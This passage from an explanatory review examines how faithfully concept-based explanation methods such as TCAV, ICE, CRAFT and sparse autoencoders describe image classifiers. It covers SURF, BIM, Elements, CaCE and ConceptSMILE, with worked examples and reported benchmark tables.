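| SURF: logit error | 0 | 2.70 | 3.17 |
| SURF: top predictions matched | 100% | 97.5% | 1.3% |

SURF clearly detects the random importances, but ICE's measure can't because its calculation never uses them. A user who read those importances would be misled even though the explanation had a perfect score.

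However, the size of SURF's increase needs careful interpretation. With random importances, the CAVs were still correct and the surrogate still matched 97.5% of the top predictions, yet the probability error was almost as high as for a completely random explanation. The likely reason is the scale of the random importances, which Kumar and Ahuja drew from between 0 and 1. The correct class's logit was then wrong by 83% of its size on average.

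Suppose the correct class has a logit of 7 and the other 100 classes have logits of 0, so the correct class has a probability of 92%. If the surrogate reduces the 7 to 1.2, the correct class still ranks first, but its probability falls to 3%, a probability error of 0.88. The check therefore shows that SURF detects importances of the wrong size. A harder check would shuffle the true importances between classes, so that they were wrong but had realistic sizes.

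The measure that preferred the random explanation to the perfect one was based on completeness, but the check put that measure at a disadvantage. The perfect explanation has one concept per class, and Kumar and Ahuja's version of the measure calculates each class's logit from that class's concept alone. In Yeh and colleagues' original version, the small network receives the scores for all concepts together.

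### Seven methods on the same network

Kumar and Ahuja then used SURF to test seven unsupervised concept methods, with five concepts per class. MCD and HU-MCD represent each concept by several directions instead of one, and C-SHAP is Yeh and colleagues' method. The last two columns come from the appendix, which repeats the test on two other image classifiers.

| Method | Top predictions matched, ResNet-50 | Logit error, ResNet-50 | Probability error, ResNet-50 | Probability error, VGG11 | Probability error, InceptionV3 |
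|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 99.2% | 1.04 | 0.195 | 0.567 | 0.226 |
| HU-MCD | 99.7% | 1.97 | 0.384 | – | – |
| MCD | 99.4% | 2.60 | 0.426 | 0.738 | 0.327 |
| ICE | 98.9% | 3.33 | 0.628 | 0.616 | 0.595 |
| CRAFT | 90.6% | 3.19 | 0.878 | 0.844 | 0.652 |
| C-SHAP | 6.3% | 3.28 | 0.882 | 0.884 | 0.754 |
| CDISCO | 0.2% | 3.40 | 0.932 | 0.936 | 0.847 |

Kumar and Ahuja conclude that none of the methods is faithful. On the ResNet-50, C-SHAP did about as badly as the random explanation in the check, and CDISCO did worse. The sparse autoencoder had the lowest probability error on all three networks, but its error of 0.195 on the ResNet-50 is about the size of the error in the zebra example. Whether that is acceptable depends on the use, and they don't set a limit. In estimating age from a face, the sparse autoencoder's surrogate differed from the network by 3.67 years on average,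 while the network was wrong by 5.14 years.

ICE matched 98.9% of the top predictions on the ResNet-50 despite a probability error of 0.628, because a match only requires the surrogate to rank the network's top class first, by any margin. If the surrogate halves the logit of 7 in the earlier example, that class still ranks first, but its probability drops from 92% to 25% and the error is 0.67. ICE also put the remaining classes in nearly random order, with a rank correlation of 0.093 between its logits and the network's.

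Kumar and Ahuja attribute such errors partly to finding concepts separately for each class. ICE learns its horse concepts only from horse photographs, but the surrogate must score those concepts in a zebra photograph to calculate that photograph's horse logit. ICE, MCD and HU-MCD also keep a remainder that the concepts don't explain. SURF leaves this remainder out because a reader can't interpret it.

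Another part of ICE's error may come from the importances it was given. Kumar and Ahuja used TCAV scores, according to the appendix, whereas Kůr and colleagues report that ICE's own explanations show weights calculated from the network's last layer. In the example with (5, 4), those weights are 2.5 for "striped" and 2 for "hooves", which give the true logit of 2 × 2.5 + 1 × 2 = 7. Both TCAV scores are 1 because both concepts raise the logit everywhere, so the surrogate gives 2 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 3.

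A TCAV score is a share of inputs and was not designed as a weight in a sum. Kumar and Ahuja calculated the importances for MCD and HU-MCD from the last layer's weights, so the comparison with ICE is uneven. ICE might have scored better with its own weights, but it would still have difficulty with photographs of other classes.

### How many concepts does faithfulness take?

A longer list of concepts can describe more of what the network does, but readers can take in only a limited number. Kumar and Ahuja found that the benefit of a longer list depends on the method. As the number of concepts grew, CDISCO, CRAFT, C-SHAP and ICE improved only slightly or got worse on at least one of the two errors. The sparse autoencoder improved at first and then fluctuated. Only MCD and HU-MCD improved steadily before reaching a plateau. Kumar and Ahuja suggest choosing the number of concepts at which improvement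 levels off.

*FACE* reports a similar curve. On ImageNet and on COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes, its insertion and deletion scores rose sharply between 5 and 25 concepts and gained little after that. Ramaswamy and colleagues put the limit for readers at 32, so 25 concepts may be manageable, though slow to read. *FACE* didn't test whether people understand its concepts, and it acknowledges that the penalty on predictions could make them harder to interpret.

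The number of concepts can also understate how much a reader must follow. If an MCD explanation has five concepts and each one covers four directions, SURF's surrogate adds up 20 products. HU-MCD was more faithful than MCD only when both found few concepts, so a comparison at a single number of concepts can favour either method. An evaluator should compare methods at the number of concepts that users will see, and count directions as well as concepts.

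### Where SURF stops

SURF covers only the network's final layer. A weighted sum is a fair surrogate there because the layer itself computes one. Kumar and Ahuja accept that SURF doesn't apply to earlier layers, where the path to the output isn't linear. A SURF score therefore can't show whether an explanation of a middle layer is faithful, or how the network recognised stripes.

The randomisation check uses that same final layer as its perfect explanation. For each class, the appendix takes the layer's list of weights and uses its direction as the single CAV and its length as the importance. If a class's weights are (3, 4), the CAV is (0.6, 0.8) and the importance is 5. For an activation of (5, 4), the surrogate gives (5 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8) × 5 = 31, and the layer itself gives 5 × 3 + 4 × 4 = 31. SURF had to score this explanation as perfect because the explanation and the surrogate were the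 same calculation. The check is good at exposing measures that ignore part of an explanation, but it can't show that a weighted sum is the right standard for every explanation.

An explanation can also be true without being a weighted sum. "The output is 1 if exactly one of the two concepts is present" would correctly describe the network in Yeh and colleagues' example, but no set of importances for the two concepts could reproduce the network's output.

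The perfect explanation is also useless to a reader. It attributes the answer "zebra" to the activation pointing in the zebra direction. It has no error and uses only one concept per class, so it would score best on both faithfulness and brevity. This example shows why SURF must be paired with a test of whether people can interpret the concepts, as Kumar and Ahuja recommend.

### Could one measure settle the matter?

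Different measures can rank the same methods differently. CRAFT had a much better deletion score than ICE in *FACE*'s tests on ImageNet, but ICE had the lower probability error in Kumar and Ahuja's benchmark. The two studies used different networks, images and numbers of concepts, so their results don't directly contradict each other. Still, someone choosing between CRAFT and ICE after reading only one of the papers would make a different choice depending on which one they read.

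In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) prove that such reversals can happen even for one network and one input. They study explanations that score or select input features, not concepts, but two of their criteria closely resemble the insertion and deletion tests. Sufficiency tests whether the output stays high with only the selected features, and comprehensiveness tests whether it falls without them.

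Suppose a network gives "zebra" a probability of 0.9 if it detects either stripes and a mane or hooves and a tail, and 0.1 otherwise. A photograph shows all four features.

| Concepts in the explanation | Probability with only these | Probability without these | Better on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stripes and mane | 0.9 | 0.9 | Sufficiency |
| Stripes and hooves | 0.1 | 0.1 | Comprehensiveness |

Suppose a network predicts "zebra" from either stripes and a mane or hooves and a tail, and an image shows all four. Stripes and a mane are enough for the prediction, but removing them doesn't change it because the hooves and tail remain. Removing the stripes and hooves does prevent the prediction, although those two alone aren't enough to produce it. A test of which concepts are sufficient and a test of which removals change the prediction therefore give different results. Both results are correct,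 and more accurate measurement wouldn't make them agree.

Shanklin and colleagues conclude that faithfulness is an incomplete requirement. An explanation should be accurate, but a list of important features doesn't specify whether the features are sufficient, necessary or something else. An evaluator has to decide what the explanation is supposed to mean, which altered inputs to compare and how to combine the results. The explanation's intended use can justify some of these decisions.

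Their example is the notice that American lenders must send when they refuse credit, stating the principal reasons. The official guidance forbids omitting any principal reason and suggests comparing the applicant with the average of those who scored at or slightly above the pass mark. For credit decisions, the guidance therefore offers an answer to what should replace a removed feature. For an image network, the user's question can determine the replacement. Someone who asks why the network answered "zebra" and not "horse" should replace the stripes with a plain coat, not with grey paint.

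If an explanation displays importances, a measure that ignores them is inadequate for any use. After ruling out clearly inadequate measures, evaluators should choose the one that fits the claim they want to rely on. Sufficiency suits the claim that the concepts are enough, and deletion suits the claim that the network needs them. SURF suits an explanation whose importances readers will add up.

None of these tests quite fits a TCAV score, which measures how often a small move towards a concept raises the logit. A closer test would be to fade the stripes slightly in 100 zebra photographs and count how many zebra logits fall. If the score is 0.8, about 80 should fall. If only 50 do, either the CAV doesn't represent stripes or moving along it doesn't affect the logit in the same way as visibly changing the stripes. Fading can introduce other changes, but a zebra with pale stripes is much closer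 to a real photograph than one with grey patches.

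## Testing a method where the right answer is known

When two methods disagree about an ordinary network, an evaluator usually can't tell which one is wrong. Some researchers therefore build test cases where they know the right answer. They may train a network on pictures in which only one clue predicts the class, so an accurate network must have used that clue. Or they may change one concept in a picture, keep the rest the same, and record how much the output changes.

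### Captions on cabs and cucumbers

Kim and colleagues ran a test of this kind on TCAV. They took photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers and wrote a caption in each one. They trained four networks, each on a version of the dataset with a different level of caption noise. In the cleanest version, every photograph of a cab had the caption "cab". In the others, a random word such as "rabbit" replaced the correct caption with a set probability, such as 30%. A network could learn to classify the photographs by the object, the caption or both.

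To find out which, they tested the networks on photographs without captions. A network should do well on these if it relied on the objects and badly if it relied on the captions. They then computed an image CAV from each class's photographs and a caption CAV from captions surrounded by randomly shuffled pixels.

For cabs, all four networks relied more on the image than on the caption, and the TCAV score for the image concept was high in each. For cucumbers, the networks sometimes relied on the caption and sometimes on the image. As the captions became less reliable, both accuracy without captions and the TCAV score for the image concept rose.

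Kim and colleagues show this match in a chart but give no statistic for it. Four networks are also too few to prove much, since a method that ranked them at random would get the order exactly right one time in 24.

They rightly call their ground truth approximate, because accuracy without captions shows only that the image is enough for the right answer. The caption may still matter when it is there. Suppose the sight of a cab adds 3 to the cab logit, a caption adds 5 to the logit of the class it names, and all other logits are 0. Without captions, the network predicts "cab" every time, so the test indicates that it relies on the image. But if the cab is captioned "cucumber", the network predicts "cucumber". Swapping in wrong captions would therefore be a better check than removing them.

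### Fifty people and the saliency maps

Kim and colleagues also tested whether people would have drawn the same conclusion from saliency maps. They recruited 50 online workers and used two of the networks, one trained with captions that were always right and one with captions that were always random. Each worker judged one network in six tasks, one for each combination of three classes and two kinds of saliency map. In each task, the worker saw four photographs with their maps, rated the importance of the image and of the caption on 10-point scales, and rated their confidence on a 5-point scale.

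Workers using the maps identified the more important concept 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In more than half of the conditions, their ratings either showed no significant difference or favoured the wrong concept. Workers were about as likely to be very confident when they were wrong as when they were right. Whenever they identified the right concept with one kind of map, they did not with the other. Even when the network had been trained on random captions, which could not help it classify the images, workers saw no clear difference in importance between the two concepts for the cabs.

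These results count against the two kinds of saliency map, but they don't show that people do better with TCAV, because no group of workers saw TCAV results. The study compares a calculated score with judgements people made from pictures. A fair trial would give another 50 workers the TCAV scores for the same networks and ask them the same questions. Adebayo and colleagues later showed people TCAV scores, but asked them whether they would recommend a network, not which concept mattered more to it.

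### Objects pasted into scenes

Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, built a larger test, known as BIM or BAM. They cut out ten kinds of object, such as dogs and backpacks, and pasted them into ten kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and bamboo forests. They made 1,000 pictures for each pairing of object and scene, or 100,000 in all. They trained one network to name the object and another to name the scene, then tested both on pictures with parts missing.

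| Test pictures | Object network's accuracy | Scene network's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Objects in scenes | 91.1% | 94.0% |
| Objects on a grey background | 93.1% | 9.8% |
| Scenes without objects | 9.7% | 95.5% |

Guessing would be right 10% of the time, so each network fails without its own part of the picture and manages well without the other. Yang and Kim don't claim to know exactly how much a dog matters to either network. They claim only that it matters more to the object network, and they score explanation methods on whether they find this difference:

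model contrast score = concept's score in the object network − concept's score in the scene network

If TCAV gives "dog" a score of 0.9 in the object network and 0.3 in the scene network, the contrast is the difference, 0.6. The fake program that computes its score from the letters of the concept's name has a contrast of zero, because it gives both networks the same score. TCAV had the highest contrast of the methods tested, just ahead of GradCAM, a saliency method that uses the last convolutional layer.

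Yang and Kim also trained ten scene networks that differed in how useful a dog was as a clue. Every picture of a bamboo forest had a dog. For the first network, no other kind of scene had dogs. For the second, every picture of one other kind of scene had a dog too, and so on until all ten kinds did. They then removed the dogs from the bamboo forests and measured how much accuracy each network lost.

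| Kinds of scene with dogs | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with the dog | 97% | 98% | 96% | 95% | 96% | 95% | 92% | 93% | 92% | 95% |
| Accuracy without the dog | 78% | 77% | 81% | 75% | 78% | 81% | 93% | 93% | 93% | 93% |
| Loss in points | 19 | 21 | 15 | 20 | 18 | 14 | −1 | 0 | −1 | 2 |

TCAV's scores followed these losses more closely than any other method's, with GradCAM again close behind. However, the losses fall into two groups, 14 to 21 points for the first six networks and at most 2 for the rest. The high correlation therefore shows mainly that TCAV can separate networks that use the dog from those that hardly use it, and is weak evidence that TCAV can measure finer differences.

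### Shapes with seven controlled properties

Nicolson and colleagues wanted a dataset that would help to answer three questions:

- Does the network represent the concept?
- Does the network use the concept for its prediction?
- How does the network represent concepts that are correlated?

They argue that BIM can't answer the last two questions, because real photographs make it hard to establish how concepts relate to the classes or to each other. This seems too strong for the question of use, since removing the dogs from the photographs does show whether a network needs them. The argument holds for correlation, because nobody can say how similar a network's vectors for "dog" and "bedroom" should be.

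The Elements dataset consists of pictures of simple objects drawn by a program. The user controls seven properties of each object: colour, brightness, size, shape, texture, position in the picture, and a small shift in how the texture lies on the object. A standard picture has four objects, with six possible colours, five shapes and three textures. The classes are combinations of properties, such as "striped squares" or "spotted cyan triangles", and one picture can belong to several classes.

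The class definitions determine the right answer. A picture with a striped square and a plain triangle contains both stripes and a triangle, but no striped triangle, so a network can't succeed by detecting the two concepts separately. Nicolson and colleagues reason that a network that gets nearly every class right must use the concepts as the definitions do. Their network reached 99.98% accuracy on pictures outside the training set. For "striped triangles", a good method should then give high scores to "stripes" and "triangle", and low or insignificant scores to all other concepts.

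Generating a picture takes 0.004 seconds, compared with 4 seconds for CLEVR, an older dataset of rendered 3D shapes. This speed is useful because each question about a network may need its own version of the training pictures and its own probe dataset.

Accuracy is not a reliable guide to which clues a network uses if the training pictures contain a redundant one, as in the version of Elements where only triangles could be red. Testing whether a network uses colour would require changing a shape's colour and leaving the rest of the picture alone.

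### Cars, bicycles and the effect of a change

Confounding occurs when two concepts appear together so often that the effect of one looks like an effect of the other. *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)* (Goyal, Feder and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with street photographs in which cars and bicycles have a correlation of 0.8.

Suppose that out of 100 photographs, 45 show both a car and a bicycle, 45 show neither, 5 show only a car and 5 show only a bicycle. The correlation between cars and bicycles is then 0.8. The network ignores cars and outputs a bicycle probability of 0.9 if there is a bicycle and 0.1 if there isn't.

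The average output for the 50 photographs with cars is (45 × 0.9 + 5 × 0.1) / 50 = 0.82. For the 50 without cars, it is (5 × 0.9 + 45 × 0.1) / 50 = 0.18. The difference of 0.64 makes cars look important. But the average output for all 100 photographs is 0.5 whether someone edits a car into every photograph or edits every car out.

| Concept | Difference between existing photographs | Difference after editing |
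|---|---|---|
| Car | 0.64 | 0 |
| Bicycle | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Goyal and colleagues call the result of the editing the causal concept effect. With f(I) for the network's output on picture I, and E for an average over pictures,

causal concept effect = E[f(I) | do(C = 1)] − E[f(I) | do(C = 0)]

The word "do" means setting the concept C to present (1) or absent (0), instead of selecting pictures in which it already has that value. The calculation needs only the network's outputs, so it also works on a service that doesn't expose the network's activations. But the concept must be able to change while everything else stays the same, which is impossible if two concepts exclude each other.

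The same correlation can make TCAV give a wrong result, much as it did with the red triangles. Most photographs with cars also contain bicycles, so the CAV for "car" points partly towards bicycles. Moving the activations along this CAV raises the bicycle logit, even though the network ignores cars. A probe dataset in which bicycles appeared in half the photographs with cars and half of those without would remove this error.

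### How TCAV did against the causal effect

Goyal and colleagues tested this on a network that told horizontal bars from vertical ones. The bars were red or green, like those in Schrouff and colleagues' later experiment. Because a program drew the pictures, they could redraw each bar in the other colour and calculate the true effect of colour exactly. They varied how closely colour matched direction in the training pictures. The row for 90% comes from a separate example in the paper.

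| Red bars among horizontal / vertical | True effect of colour | Difference without editing | TCAV score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% / 40% | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.76 |
| 90% / 10% | 0.00 | – | 1.00 |
| 99% / 50% | 0.39 | 0.69 | 0.96 |
| 98% / 2% | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| 99% / 1% | 0.58 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

They conclude that TCAV overestimates the importance of colour. The numbers in the last three rows don't support this, because the causal effect is a change in probability and the TCAV score is a share of inputs. A concept can raise the logit for 96% of inputs and still change the probability by only 0.39 on average.

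The rows with no effect are more damaging. A user who saw a score of 1.00 would conclude that the network relies on colour, but the network gives the same answer when the colour changes. Goyal and colleagues suspect that the correlation produced the high score, as in the car example. Alternatively, colour may have moved the logit very slightly in the same direction every time, which TCAV would count in full. The score can't be used even to rank these networks, because the network at 90%, where colour had no effect, scored as high as the one in which colour had its largest effect.

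Most real concepts are harder to edit than the colour of a bar. To find out whether a network's "doctor" class depends on gender, someone would have to replace each male doctor with a woman in the same clothes and pose. Goyal and colleagues propose training a second network to generate pictures from concept labels. This network generates pairs of pictures that are meant to differ in only one concept, and the average difference in the classifier's outputs estimates the concept's effect. These estimates were within 0.05 of the true effect for the bars and within 0.07 for objects pasted into bathrooms and showers. A variant that altered existing pictures often gave values well below the true effect, such as 0.30 instead of 0.58.

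The generating network learns from the same confounded pictures, so it may draw a car whenever it draws a bicycle. Goyal and colleagues suggest two checks, which they ran on coloured handwritten digits. The estimated effect should be large when the concept is the class itself, and it was 0.152 out of a possible 0.2. It should be close to zero when the concept is a label assigned by coin toss, and it was 0.003. Failing either check suggests that an estimate is badly wrong, though passing both doesn't prove it right.

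### An audit without an answer key

ConceptSMILE, by Mollapour and colleagues, also changes pictures and records the effects, but there is no known answer for what the model relies on. It audits two systems that score concepts in photographs of the retina: lesions, blood vessels and the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. One is MedSAM, which outlines structures in medical images, and the other is a vision-language model that answers a fixed question about the picture.

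The audit divides each photograph into about seven regions and makes 50 copies with different regions blacked out. It records how each concept's score changes and fits a surrogate model that predicts the change from which regions are blacked out. On 40 photographs, the surrogate explained about 85% of the variation in MedSAM's scores and 51% of the variation in the vision-language model's scores.

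ConceptSMILE compares its results with reference labels, which mark the regions that contain the relevant evidence. These labels show where the evidence is in the eye, not which regions the model used. For example, the model might locate the optic disc from the blood vessels that converge on it. A truthful explanation would then highlight the vessels and score worse against the labels.

For lesions in one of the four datasets, the audit of MedSAM ranked a relevant region above an irrelevant one only about 22% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Yet lesions also had the best faithfulness of the three concepts in that dataset, with a correlation of 0.62 between how much relevant evidence was hidden and how much the score changed. Without knowing what MedSAM relies on, an evaluator can't tell which result to believe.

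A similar doubt applies to the stability test, in which Mollapour and colleagues add a date or a hospital logo to the photograph and check that the explanation stays the same. If the system reacts to logos, a faithful explanation should change. They accept that the audit doesn't prove causation and recommend combining it with direct changes to concepts. The audit also examines only the concept scores, so it can't test whether a concept affects a diagnosis.

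### Building a test for one's own model

Suppose a hospital wants to know whether TCAV would reveal that an X-ray network relies on the tag in the corner of the picture. It can train several copies of the network on its own X-rays, adding tags to different shares of the diseased and healthy patients. It then adds and removes the tag on new X-rays and records how much the probability of disease changes. The results might look like this:

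| Copy | Tags on diseased / healthy | Measured effect of the tag | What TCAV should find |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% / 50% | 0.00 | No influence |
| B | 90% / 10% | 0.00 | No influence |
| C | 98% / 2% | 0.20 | Some influence |
| D | 100% / 0% | 0.55 | More than in copy C |

The hospital must measure the effect of a planted clue, because a network may not use it. The bars network did not use colour even when 90% of horizontal bars were red. Goyal and colleagues also found that networks used pasted objects only when the two scenes were easy to confuse, so they chose bathrooms and showers.

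Copy B is the most informative because a method that only detects correlations will fail on it but pass on the other three. For copies A and B, the scores should not differ from those of random CAVs. A hospital that finds a high score for copy B should try a probe dataset with equal numbers of diseased patients among the tagged and untagged X-rays before rejecting the method.

The test needs several networks of each kind, because networks trained on the same pictures can still differ. Even if a method raises no false alarms on ten networks that ignore the tag, its false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 26%. The planted effects should also cover a range of strengths. Yang and Kim trained ten networks but got only two clearly different levels of reliance, which limits what their correlation can show.

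An auditor who can't retrain the network can still add tags to its inputs or remove them. This measures the tag's effect directly, so the auditor doesn't need TCAV for that concept. Training the copies is meant to show how far to trust TCAV on concepts that are hard to edit, such as a patient's sex.

### Why success may not carry over

Planted concepts are usually easier to find than natural ones. The objects pasted into the bathrooms always had the same size and position, and a caption is a line of text, whereas signs of disease vary from patient to patient. Adebayo and colleagues found that TCAV detected a planted tag or stripes but had trouble detecting a blurred background. A hospital that suspects a diffuse signal, such as a difference in exposure between two scanners, should therefore test the method with a planted concept that is also diffuse.

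The probe pictures are also better than most users will have. In Elements, the program that draws the training pictures also draws the examples of "red", so they differ from the negative examples almost only in colour. If a user collects 30 pictures from a search engine, they may differ in other ways too. The test should therefore use probe pictures collected the way users will collect them, even though this will probably lower the method's results.

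A six-layer network trained on coloured shapes may also represent concepts more simply than a large network trained on photographs. Even a copy with the same architecture as the hospital's network was trained on altered pictures, so it may store the tag differently from how the original stores its own shortcuts.

Yang and Kim accept that a good result on their dataset doesn't guarantee correct explanations of real photographs, but they argue that a method that fails an easy test will probably fail a harder one. An artificial test is therefore more useful for ruling out methods than for approving them, provided the failure comes from the method and not from a badly chosen probe dataset.
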